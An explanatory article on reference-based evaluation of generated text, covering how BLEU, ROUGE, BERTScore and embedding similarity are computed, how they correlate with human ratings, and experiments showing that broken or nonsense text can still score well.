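# Token-overlap scores and sentence-embedding similarity for evaluating LLM-generated text

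## Judging generated text against a reference

In reference-based evaluation, a program scores a machine-written text (the *candidate*) by comparing it with a text that people already accept as a good answer (the *reference*). Researchers developed the method for machine translation and summarization. Two of the oldest scores, BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), are still widely used and count the words and phrases that the candidate and reference share. BERTScore (2019) matches more loosely, pairing each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text. All three add up matches between parts of the two texts, so they can all be called *overlap scores*.

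Critics of overlap scores argue that a candidate text can score well by using the right technical vocabulary, even if its sentences together make no claim. They propose converting each whole text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the two lists, though this may not solve the problem even if the criticism is right. *Re2* (2025), which introduced a dataset of peer reviews, reports embedding similarity alongside BERTScore, on the grounds that an embedding represents the meaning of an entire sentence while BERTScore works from individual words.

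Developers use token-overlap and sentence-embedding scores because human ratings are expensive. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) needed 12,800 ratings to cover 16 summarization models on just 100 news articles, with eight raters for every summary. Most studies collect far fewer. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people rated long generated texts. Among the papers that gave figures, the median was three raters and 170 texts, and no paper had calculated how many texts it needed to detect a difference. Specialist raters cost more, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. A developer can't afford to pay such rates every week to evaluate thousands of outputs from each new version of a model.

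*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic scores in about 95% of them. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. The share using LLM judges (language models prompted to rate or compare texts) rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but BLEU and ROUGE remained in use.

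### Tokens, n-grams and vectors

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the north pier" contains two 2-grams, "the north" and "north pier". Counting shared n-grams requires no model, but synonyms don't count as matches.

To give that credit, a score needs some measure of meaning, and this is where vectors come in. A *vector* is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing somewhere in space. Models assign vectors to pieces of text in such a way that similar meanings tend to get arrows pointing in similar directions. The usual test of direction is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

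$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The numerator of cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) leaves the score at 0.96 because only direction matters. Vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions score −1. Text embeddings have many more than two entries; one OpenAI model outputs 1,536 numbers for each text.

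Embedding-based scores depend heavily on what each vector represents. Early methods such as Word2Vec gave each word one vector for all its uses. A *contextual embedding* represents a token in one particular place, so "discharge" gets one vector in a sentence about hospital beds and another in a sentence about batteries. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced the score of the same name, which compares candidate and reference token by token using contextual embeddings. A *sentence embedding* is one vector for a whole sentence or passage, produced by a *sentence encoder*, a model trained to give texts of similar meaning nearby vectors. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to run each text through a language model, pool its token vectors into one (*pooling* usually means averaging) and take the cosine of the two resulting vectors. The score therefore depends on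 the encoder and the pooling method.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) orders a version of ROUGE, BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity from purely lexical to fully semantic comparison. The paper tests whether a model had memorized certain passages. Closeness to the original is the right thing to measure for that purpose, but judging quality requires more.

### Five qualities, and the one that the scores compute

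Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* that generated text is harder to evaluate than most output because there is no single correct answer and there are several qualities to assess. Fabbri and colleagues asked their raters about coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, which means agreement with the facts in the source document. Similarity to the reference is a fifth quality.

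Token-overlap scores and sentence-embedding similarity can easily disagree. Suppose a news article reports that a bridge has closed and mentions in passing that it opened in 1962. The reference summary is "The bridge closed on Monday because inspectors found a crack in the north pier."

| Quality | Meaning | A candidate that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts connect, so that a reader can follow what the text claims and why | "A lorry hit the bridge on Monday. The damage forced the city to close it." (inaccurate) |
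| Fluency | Each sentence is well formed | "Inspectors found a crack. The bridge opened in 1962. It closed on Monday." (incoherent: nothing links the crack to the closure) |
| Relevance | The text picks out what matters in the source | "Bridge close Monday, crack find north pier by inspector." (not fluent) |
| Factual accuracy | The source supports every statement | "The bridge opened in 1962." (irrelevant) |
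| Similarity to the reference | The text is close to the reference in wording or meaning | "The bridge closed on Monday because inspectors found no crack in the north pier." (inaccurate) |

Real models produce such mixtures too. In Fabbri and colleagues' data, one summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped said that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". Three expert raters gave it an average of 5.0 out of 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Another model's summary of the same story said that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency.

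BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the cosine of two sentence embeddings all measure how similar a candidate text is to a reference. They directly measure only the bottom row of the table. They can track the other four rows only to the extent that better texts are also closer to the reference. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) identify the idea that more similar means better as the assumption underlying the whole method.

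Sometimes the reference itself is bad. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) gives an example from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset. The reference answer to a question about when in pregnancy you can feel a fetus move was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, but systems that returned the same words got a perfect ROUGE score of 1.0. News summaries have a milder form of this problem. The references in SummEval averaged only 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, because the dataset's makers had often just joined bullet points together. Summaries that matched these references perfectly would have been less coherent, on average, than summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article, which scored 4.16.

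The assumption also fails where good answers differ from one another. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared human peer reviews with each other and found BERTScores of only about 12 to 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. A low score alone therefore can't show whether a machine-written review is bad or just different from the reference.

Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that when authors mentioned an automatic score, they stated which quality it was supposed to measure only 21 to 36% of the time.

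### How a score is itself judged

The standard test of a score is to have people rate a set of texts, compute the score for the same texts, and see how well the two sets of numbers agree. Most studies report the agreement as a correlation coefficient, and two coefficients are especially common.

*Pearson's r* measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots scores against ratings. With scores $x_i$, ratings $z_i$ and their means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$:

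$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear relation.

*Kendall's tau* ignores the size of the gaps and looks only at order. Take every possible pair, count the pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs. (Raters who use a 1-to-5 scale produce many ties, and a variant called tau-b corrects for them.) Three systems are enough to show it:

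| System | Mean human rating | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 0.61 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.64 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.40 |

There are three pairs. The raters and the score agree that A beats C and that B beats C, but they disagree about A and B. Tau is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

Pearson's r for the same table is 0.96. Nearly all of that correlation comes from C, which is so much worse than the others that any sensible score would rank it last. The score gets the only close comparison, between A and B, wrong. Wei and Jia (2021) warn in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that unusually good or bad systems can inflate r arbitrarily, and that real test sets often contain such systems.

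Tau is easier to interpret because it can be converted into a number of pairs ranked in the same order. Fabbri and colleagues report a tau of 0.21 between BERTScore and the experts' ratings of coherence. The released data covers 17 systems, or 136 pairs, so BERTScore ordered about 82 pairs the same way as the experts and about 54 the opposite way, whereas random guessing would be expected to match the experts on 68.

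Researchers often call human ratings the "gold standard", but they are less reliable than that name suggests. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first tried the same four qualities as SummEval. Agreement between raters was roughly zero, and the study kept only coherence and consistency. In SummEval, agreement among the three experts was 0.41 in the first round, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they reconsidered their disputed ratings and could see one another's. Crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. No score can agree with people much better than people agree among themselves, so a middling coefficient is partly due to disagreement among the raters.

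### Whole systems and single texts

People use scores to back two different claims, as *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out: that one system writes better summaries than another, or that one summary is better than another summary of the same document. *System-level agreement* concerns the claim about systems. The evaluator averages the scores of each system over all its outputs, does the same with the human ratings, and correlates the averages. *Item-level agreement* concerns single texts, and there is more than one way to compute it. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, write $x_{ij}$ for the score of system $i$ on input $j$ and $z_{ij}$ for the human rating. With $N$ systems, $M$ inputs and $c$ for whichever coefficient one prefers, agreement on systems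 and agreement on rival outputs for the same input are:

$$C_{\text{system}} = c\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j} x_{ij}\big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j} z_{ij}\big)_{i=1}^{N}\Big) \qquad C_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} c\big((x_{ij})_{i=1}^{N},\ (z_{ij})_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

One can also correlate scores and ratings across the outputs of a single system, or throw every text into one pool. (Gao and colleagues keep the label "item level" for the single-system version; other authors say "segment", "instance" or "summary" level.)

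A score can rank systems reliably but individual texts poorly, because averaging over many texts cancels most of its random error. Suppose a score's error on any one text is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and two models differ in true quality by 0.05 on the same scale. Given one text from each model, differing in quality by that amount, the score will put them in the right order about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. With scores averaged over 1,000 texts from each model, the standard deviation of the error in the difference falls to about 0.009, and the score picks the better model practically every time.

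Token-overlap scores often match human ratings better for whole systems than for single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, in translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single segments. Chaganty and colleagues found the same split on MS MARCO, where ROUGE-L matched human judgments well for whole systems, but its correlation with them on one system's individual answers was 0.31.

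Their breakdown of 1,455 distinct answers also bears on the criticism of overlap scores. Of the 304 answers that scored above 0.5, 285 were correct, but so were 815 of the 1,151 that scored below 0.5. In this sample, ROUGE-L rarely gave a wrong answer a high score but often gave low scores to correct answers with unexpected wording, which is the opposite of the failure that critics describe. However, these were short answers to factual questions, and a long technical passage has far more room for matching vocabulary without a connected argument.

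Averaging over more texts removes random error but not consistent bias. If a score consistently favours one model's style, adding a thousand texts makes the result more precise but leaves the bias in place. Wei and Jia separated the two kinds of error and found that BERTScore picked the wrong system in about 10% of pairs in translation and 33% in summarization, almost entirely because of bias.

A high system-level correlation with human judgments may reveal little about how well a score compares a model with a slightly better version of it, which is usually the comparison a developer cares about. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) recalculated ROUGE's agreement with people using only pairs of systems with close scores, as in everyday development. Their best estimate of the correlation was near 0. The way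 agreement is calculated also affects which score looks best. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 scores on the SummEval data by 12 common measures of agreement, and no two measures produced the same ranking. The rankings differed most between measures calculated at different levels.

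## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are computed, and where technical words gain weight

One sentence from medicine is enough to show how the three scores work. Metformin is a diabetes drug that makes the liver release less glucose. Suppose the reference is "metformin lowers hepatic glucose output", where "hepatic" means "of the liver", and there are three candidates:

| | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
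| A, paraphrase | "the drug makes the liver release less sugar" | True and readable, though it doesn't name the drug |
| B, scramble | "hepatic metformin output glucose lowers" | The right words, but no claim |
| C, reversal | "hepatic glucose output lowers metformin" | A readable claim, but a false one, because cause and effect have changed places |

A useful score would put the paraphrase well ahead of the other two.

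### BLEU

BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, count single words, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams separately. For each length n, they compute

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{g} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where the sums run over the n-grams $g$ of all the candidates in the test set. The clipped count on top limits the credit for repetition. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without this limit, a candidate consisting of seven copies of "the" would have perfect single-word precision against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the precision is 2/7.

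Precision alone would also favour very short candidates. The two-word candidate "of the" scores 2/2 on words and 1/1 on 2-grams against any reference that contains that phrase. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, based on the total length $c$ of the candidates and the total length $r$ of the references (taking the reference closest in length when there are several):

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

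The usual settings are $N = 4$ and equal weights $w_n = 1/4$, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. If "of the" were the only candidate and the closest reference had 16 words, the penalty would be $e^{-7}$, less than a thousandth.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so all three candidates in the metformin example get a BLEU of 0. The reversal has precisions of 5/5, 2/4, 1/3 and 0/2, the scramble shares all five words with the reference but no sequence of two or more, and the paraphrase shares nothing. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that the geometric mean is harsh in such cases, but expected them to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, because BLEU adds up the counts over all the sentences. They designed BLEU to match human judgment on average over a test set and warned that scores for single sentences would often differ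 from people's. Evaluators who want single-sentence scores generally use a smoothed version that avoids the zeros. Stopping at 3-grams instead gives the reversal 0.55 but leaves the other two at 0.

BLEU heavily penalizes the right words in scrambled order. Its designers intended single-word matches to reflect whether a translation has the right content, and longer matches to reflect whether it is fluent. BLEU is much less sensitive to order over longer distances, because an n-gram counts the same wherever it occurs. *BERTScore* gives the example of turning "A because B" into "B because A", where A and B are long phrases. If each phrase has ten words and no word repeats, the swap breaks only the few n-grams that cross the joins. The precisions for one- to four-word n-grams are then 21/21, 18/20, 16/19 and 14/18, and BLEU is 0.88 even though the sentence reverses cause and effect.

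That 0.88 would be extraordinarily high in practice. Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator's work on about 500 sentences, and the same translations got 0.3468 against four references but 0.2571 against two. More references gave them more chances to match, so BLEU scores from tests with different numbers of references aren't comparable.

### ROUGE

ROUGE was designed for summaries and measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. For a single reference, Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines

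$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \in \text{reference}} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{g \in \text{reference}} \text{Count}(g)}$$

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses 2-grams. ROUGE-L instead finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has $m$ words and the candidate has $n$:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

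A very large β makes F practically equal to recall, and Lin used it that way. Setting β to 1 weights precision and recall equally, which gives F1. Current papers may describe ROUGE as a recall measure but report F1, as *Beyond Imitation* does, so readers may need to check whether a published score is recall or F1.

The difference matters most for long candidates. A 50-word passage that includes all five words of the metformin reference somewhere has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.0, but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. For the scramble and the reversal, which are exactly as long as the reference, recall and F1 are the same:

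| Candidate | BLEU (to 4-grams) | BLEU (to 3-grams) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, scramble | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, reversal | 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The only true candidate is last or tied for last in every column. ROUGE-1 gives a perfect score to the scramble, a string of words that makes no claim, just as critics of overlap scores say it would, but ROUGE-2 does not. The false statement scores higher than the scramble wherever their scores differ, because it keeps the phrase "hepatic glucose output" intact.

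Lin's example shows that ROUGE-2 can miss a change of roles. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores them 0.75 and 0.5, and Lin gives this as a reason to prefer it. That advantage doesn't hold for every example. ROUGE-S, another score in Lin's package, counts pairs of words that keep their order, however far apart they are. In another example, the scramble keeps 5 of the reference's 10 pairs and the reversal keeps only 3, so ROUGE-S ranks the scramble above the reversal, the opposite of ROUGE-L.

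For texts of several sentences, Lin's version of ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match. If a reference sentence has five words, and one candidate sentence matches the first and second while another matches the first, third and fifth, then four of the five words count as matched. Shuffling the candidate's sentences doesn't change this version of the score, even if it makes the text impossible to follow.

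BLEU and ROUGE give technical words no extra weight, so "metformin" counts as much as "the". Any advantage technical terms have probably comes from having few synonyms. Two competent writers on the same subject will both use "metformin", but one may write "lowers" and the other "reduces".

### BERTScore step by step

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. In its designers' motivating example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

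BERTScore starts with a language model that reads the two texts separately and produces a contextual embedding for every token. For English, its designers recommend RoBERTa-large. They take the vectors from layer 17 of 24 because vectors from the middle layers agreed better with human ratings of translations than those from the last layers. They used human ratings to choose the layer but didn't train BERTScore on them.

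Next, the program computes the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token. If each word is one token, the paraphrase produces a table of 5 rows and 8 columns. The program has already scaled all vectors to length 1, so the cosine $s_{ij}$ of reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$ is the dot product of their vectors.

The program then keeps the highest number in each row, which is the best match for that reference token, and averages these to get recall. Doing the same for the columns gives precision. For a reference with $m$ tokens and a candidate with $n$ tokens:

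$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This matching is called *greedy* because the program picks the best match for each token, even if that match is already paired with another token.

The similarities and weights in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column contains the idf weights explained below.

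| Reference token | Best match in A, the paraphrase | Best match in B, the scramble | idf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | drug, 0.60 | metformin, 0.90 | 6 |
| lowers | less, 0.85 | lowers, 0.84 | 3 |
| hepatic | liver, 0.70 | hepatic, 0.92 | 5 |
| glucose | sugar, 0.72 | glucose, 0.91 | 4 |
| output | release, 0.80 | output, 0.88 | 2 |
| **Recall, unweighted** | 0.734 | 0.890 | |
| **Recall, idf-weighted** | 0.707 | 0.896 | |

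In the scramble, each word's best match is the same word in the reference, but the similarity is below 1 because its different neighbours give it a different vector. The paraphrase gets a substantial score, whereas it scored zero on BLEU and ROUGE. On these numbers, it still scores 0.156 lower than the scramble. Its F1 would probably be lower still, because "makes" and the two copies of "the" also need matches in the reference and have no good ones.

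BERTScore's recall, precision and F1 can give very different results. When its designers compared 12 image-captioning systems, recall correlated at 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, compared with 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. In a test on shortened texts, recall agreed best with ratings of meaning (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), while precision agreed best with ratings of grammar (0.47, against 0.29 for recall). The designers recommend F1 overall because it was the most reliable across tasks, though most of their evidence comes from translation.

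### Idf weighting

The designers also offer an optional weighting by *inverse document frequency*, or idf, which gives rare tokens more influence. If there are $M$ references in the test set, the weight of a token $w$ is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}$$

and recall becomes a weighted average, in which $\text{idf}_i$ is the weight of reference token $i$:

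$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{idf}_i \, \max_{j}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{idf}_i}$$

With natural logarithms, a token that occurs in about one reference in 400 has a weight of 6, and a token that occurs in about one in 7 has a weight of 2. The designers consider token weighting an advantage over comparing whole-sentence vectors, which leaves no separate tokens to weight.

In the example, weighting favors the wrong candidate. It raises the scramble's recall from 0.890 to 0.896 and lowers the paraphrase's from 0.734 to 0.707, which widens the gap from 0.156 to about 0.19. The paraphrase's recall falls because "metformin" has the largest weight, and the paraphrase scores lowest on that word, having replaced it with the much vaguer "drug".

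However, the weights are computed from the test set. If every text in it is about diabetes treatment and half of the references contain "metformin", the word's weight is only 0.69, less than a quarter of the weight of "lowers". With the other weights unchanged, the gap shrinks back to 0.15. A term that occurs in every reference would have a weight of zero, apart from a small correction for unseen tokens. Idf therefore gives more weight to words that are rare in the test set, and a field's standard terms may not be rare in a specialist test set.

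The evidence for idf weighting is mixed. On captions, it raised the correlation of recall with human ratings from 0.888 to 0.917, and BERTScore's designers suggest that people care more about content words there. In translation from Turkish, it raised the system-level correlation of F1 from 0.50 to 0.83 across five systems, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.45 across 10,000 artificial systems created by mixing the outputs of real ones. Five systems are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. The designers ran the rest of their experiments without idf, and it is off in the example output published with the software, so idf can explain a high BERTScore only if the evaluator turned it on.

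### Three ways for jargon to raise a BERTScore

Technical words can gain weight through idf if the evaluator uses it and the words are rare in the test set. The other two ways are part of the basic calculation.

BERTScore matches each token separately and then averages the similarities. The formula doesn't account for how the matched words relate to one another, so a list of correct terms can receive high similarities. Long technical words may count more than once, because the model splits words missing from its vocabulary into pieces and each piece counts as a separate token in the average. If a model splits "metformin" into three pieces, the drug's name has three times the influence of a one-piece word such as "lowers". In tests by BERTScore's designers, keeping only the first piece of each word and dropping punctuation improved agreement with human ratings for some languages and reduced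 it for others.

BERTScore also lets several tokens match the same token. For the candidate "glucose glucose glucose glucose glucose", BLEU's clipping gives a single-word precision of 1/5. In BERTScore, all five tokens can match the single "glucose" in the reference, so precision could be very high. Recall partly offsets this, because "metformin" and "lowers" in the reference would have only "glucose" to match. A candidate with most of the reference's key terms and some repetition would lose less recall.

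One fix is to make tokens compete for matches. MoverScore does this by finding the smallest total movement that turns one text's set of vectors into the other's. "BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" compares the two methods on translations into English from seven languages. With every refinement from MoverScore added to both, their correlations with human ratings differed by less than 0.01 for each language, and BERTScore's greedy matching was ahead for four of the seven. So sharing matches seems to do little harm in ordinary translation. But translation systems don't usually repeat key terms excessively, so this comparison doesn't show whether sharing matters for texts that do.

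Greedy matching also gives credit for a wrong word if it is closely related to the correct one. In an example from the BERTScore paper, the reference says that people struggle to find jobs because they don't know German, and the candidate says English. Human raters ranked this pair 558th out of 560 for similarity, but BERTScore ranked it 131st because the embeddings of "English" and "German" are close and the rest of the sentence matches well.

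Numbers have the same problem. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared short sentences about revenue growth. BERTScore gave 0.964 to the pair "increased by 3.56%" and "increased by 4%", but 0.976 to "increased by 4%" and "increased by 40%", which differ by a factor of ten. This is partly because the model splits "3.56" into three tokens, while the other sentence has only one token for its number. Huang and colleagues also attribute the result to the digit that 4 and 40 share. The identical words around the two numbers seem at least as likely a cause, since the model reads "4" and "40" as two different tokens.

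Numbers do affect BERTScore, but differences between the surrounding sentences can easily outweigh their effect. When Huang and colleagues changed a number at random in nine ways, the closest value scored higher than the farthest in 92% of cases. When they compared changes made by fixed rules, such as multiplying by ten, across different sentences, the score ranked them correctly only 48% of the time, which is about chance level.

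### Do contextual vectors carry word order?

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" argues that contextual embeddings let the metric account for sentence structure even though it matches tokens one by one. Each embedding depends on the whole sentence, so "metformin" should have a different vector as the subject of "lowers" than as its object. If so, the scramble and the reversal would both score lower, even though every word has a match. The paper argues that this should make BERTScore better than BLEU at detecting when long phrases of cause and effect are swapped.

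In one supporting example, a reference and a candidate both contained the phrase "the human dignity of the man" but meant quite different things. BLEU ranked the pair 115th of 560 for similarity, while BERTScore ranked it 470th, close to the human rank of 500th.

The reply is right in principle, because rearranging the words does change the vectors, but only testing can show whether it changes them enough. The invented similarities of 0.84 to 0.92 in the table above assume a modest effect. If scrambling lowered them to 0.65, the paraphrase would score clearly higher than the scrambled sentence. BERTScore's designers tested it on a set of question pairs that included many with swapped words. It ranked a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, against 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. This is a real improvement, but BERTScore still got almost a third of the comparisons wrong.

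### Why raw scores crowd near the top

BERTScore can theoretically range from −1 to 1, but most values fall in a small part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's designers that accompanies the software, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A score of 0.85 could therefore look good even when two sentences have very little in common.

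The main reason is the geometry of the vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the vectors of several language models lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and almost 1 in the last layer. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

A few entries of the vectors cause most of this similarity between random words. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them "rogue dimensions" and found them in RoBERTa as well. For example, the cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 0.99 because both have the same large first entry. Without that entry, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. In the real models, removing just five entries brought the average similarity of random words down to 0.25 or less in every layer. The cone is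 a simplification, however. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites later work that found separate clusters within the space, with vectors spread more evenly inside each one.

BERTScore raises scores further by keeping only the best match for each token. A longer candidate has more tokens to match against, so the best match for a given reference token tends to improve even if the extra text is irrelevant. Commas, full stops and words like "the" also have good matches in almost any English sentence.

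The designers' remedy is *baseline rescaling*. They pair up random sentences from a large collection of web text, compute BERTScore for each pair, and use the average $b$ as a new zero:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

Precision and F1 are rescaled in the same way, each with its own baseline. After rescaling, a typical pair of unrelated sentences scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. On a set of translations from German, the average fell from 0.9311 to 0.5758. PyPI's *bert score* page gives an F1 of 0.959 for its example files before rescaling and 0.759 after. Those two numbers imply that random pairs of sentences average about 0.83 on the raw scale, which leaves a range of only about 0.17 between unrelated and identical sentences. Rescaling stretches each difference by a factor of about six.

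Baseline rescaling doesn't change the order of any two texts, or any Pearson or Kendall correlation with human ratings, as long as all the scores use the same baseline. With an invented baseline of 0.60, the metformin paraphrase would go from 0.734 to 0.335 and the scramble from 0.890 to 0.725. The gap would widen from 0.156 to 0.390, but the scramble would still score higher. The program rescales only after computing the score, so rogue dimensions still affect every cosine and every choice of best match.

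Rescaling does change anything that depends on the size of the numbers. A pass mark of 0.9 is much stricter on the rescaled scale than on the raw one. Percentage changes also differ. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is about 5% on the raw scale, but with a baseline of 0.83 it becomes a fall from 0.71 to 0.41, or 42%. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026), which tests scores on workflow descriptions with increasing amounts of damage, uses rescaled BERTScore and notes that its values are noticeably lower than those usually reported for translation and summarization. It treats the shift as harmless because it focuses on how the score changes as the damage gets worse. That is fair for comparing absolute drops with each other, but not for percentage drops.

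The rescaled zero also depends on the text used to compute the baseline. Random sentences from the web have almost nothing in common, but two unrelated papers on diabetes share a good deal of vocabulary and style, so they would probably score well above 0 after rescaling even if their findings had nothing to do with each other. An evaluator working in one field can get a more useful zero by computing the baseline from mismatched pairs of texts in that field.

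## Tests of whether overlap scores notice incoherent text

The criticism of overlap scores combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Scrambled or broken wording can score well.
- Fluent text can score well even if its sentences don't connect.
- Technical terms raise scores more than other words do.

In most of the experiments, which date from 2019 to 2022, researchers scramble or break the wording of a good text and check whether its score falls. A fall alone doesn't prove much, because a sound paraphrase loses points too. The harder test, as in the metformin example, is whether the score ranks the readable paraphrase above the scrambled text, as a useful score would.

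### Nonsense that outscores good summaries

The most extreme results come from Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, who set out to get high scores with worthless text. They used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short reference summaries. One article is about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen's hopes of playing for England again. Mu and Lim compared a good machine summary of it with a single full stop and with a string of fragments copied from the article, such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores were:

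| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 55.45 | 18.18 | 41.58 | 85.56 |
| Broken fragments | 56.84 | 21.51 | 44.21 | 85.95 |
| A full stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88.47 |

The fragments beat the good summary on all four scores. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, but that doesn't help them detect incoherence here because each fragment keeps the article's word order. About three-quarters of the words in a reference summary also occur in its article, so copied fragments are likely to share whole phrases with the reference.

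The full stop scores well only on BERTScore. At default settings it averages about 0.892 against ordinary sentences, whereas the best of six summarizers averaged 0.8885 on the test set. The full stop is a poor match for every word in the reference, but this lowers its score only slightly because raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale.

Incoherent text can score well even when scores are averaged over many articles. Mu and Lim also built a system that responds to every article with a block of meaningless symbols followed by fragments. Its average ROUGE-1 was 46.71, against 46.67 for the best summarizer, and a variant reached 48.18. The first version scored lower on ROUGE-2 (20.39 against 22.15) and BERTScore (87.80 against 88.85), though its BERTScore was still higher than those of three of the six summarizers.

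No real summarizer writes like this. The experiment proves that a high score doesn't guarantee readable text, but it doesn't show that high scores usually go to unreadable text. A separate check can also detect the nonsense. On a sample of 100 articles, a measure based on automatic grammar correction, where higher is worse, gave the nonsense 2.64 and the summarizers between 1.59 and 2.17.

### How far scores fall as the damage grows

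Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, increased the damage step by step. They took 2,000 texts from the same news collection and scored damaged versions against the originals, so that an undamaged text would get the maximum. At the highest level of damage, the averages were roughly as follows:

| Damage | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| All words swapped at random | Almost 0 | Above 0.2 |
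| Nearly all words dropped | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Closing words repeated many times | About 0.2 | 0 |
| Sentences negated | 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.86 |

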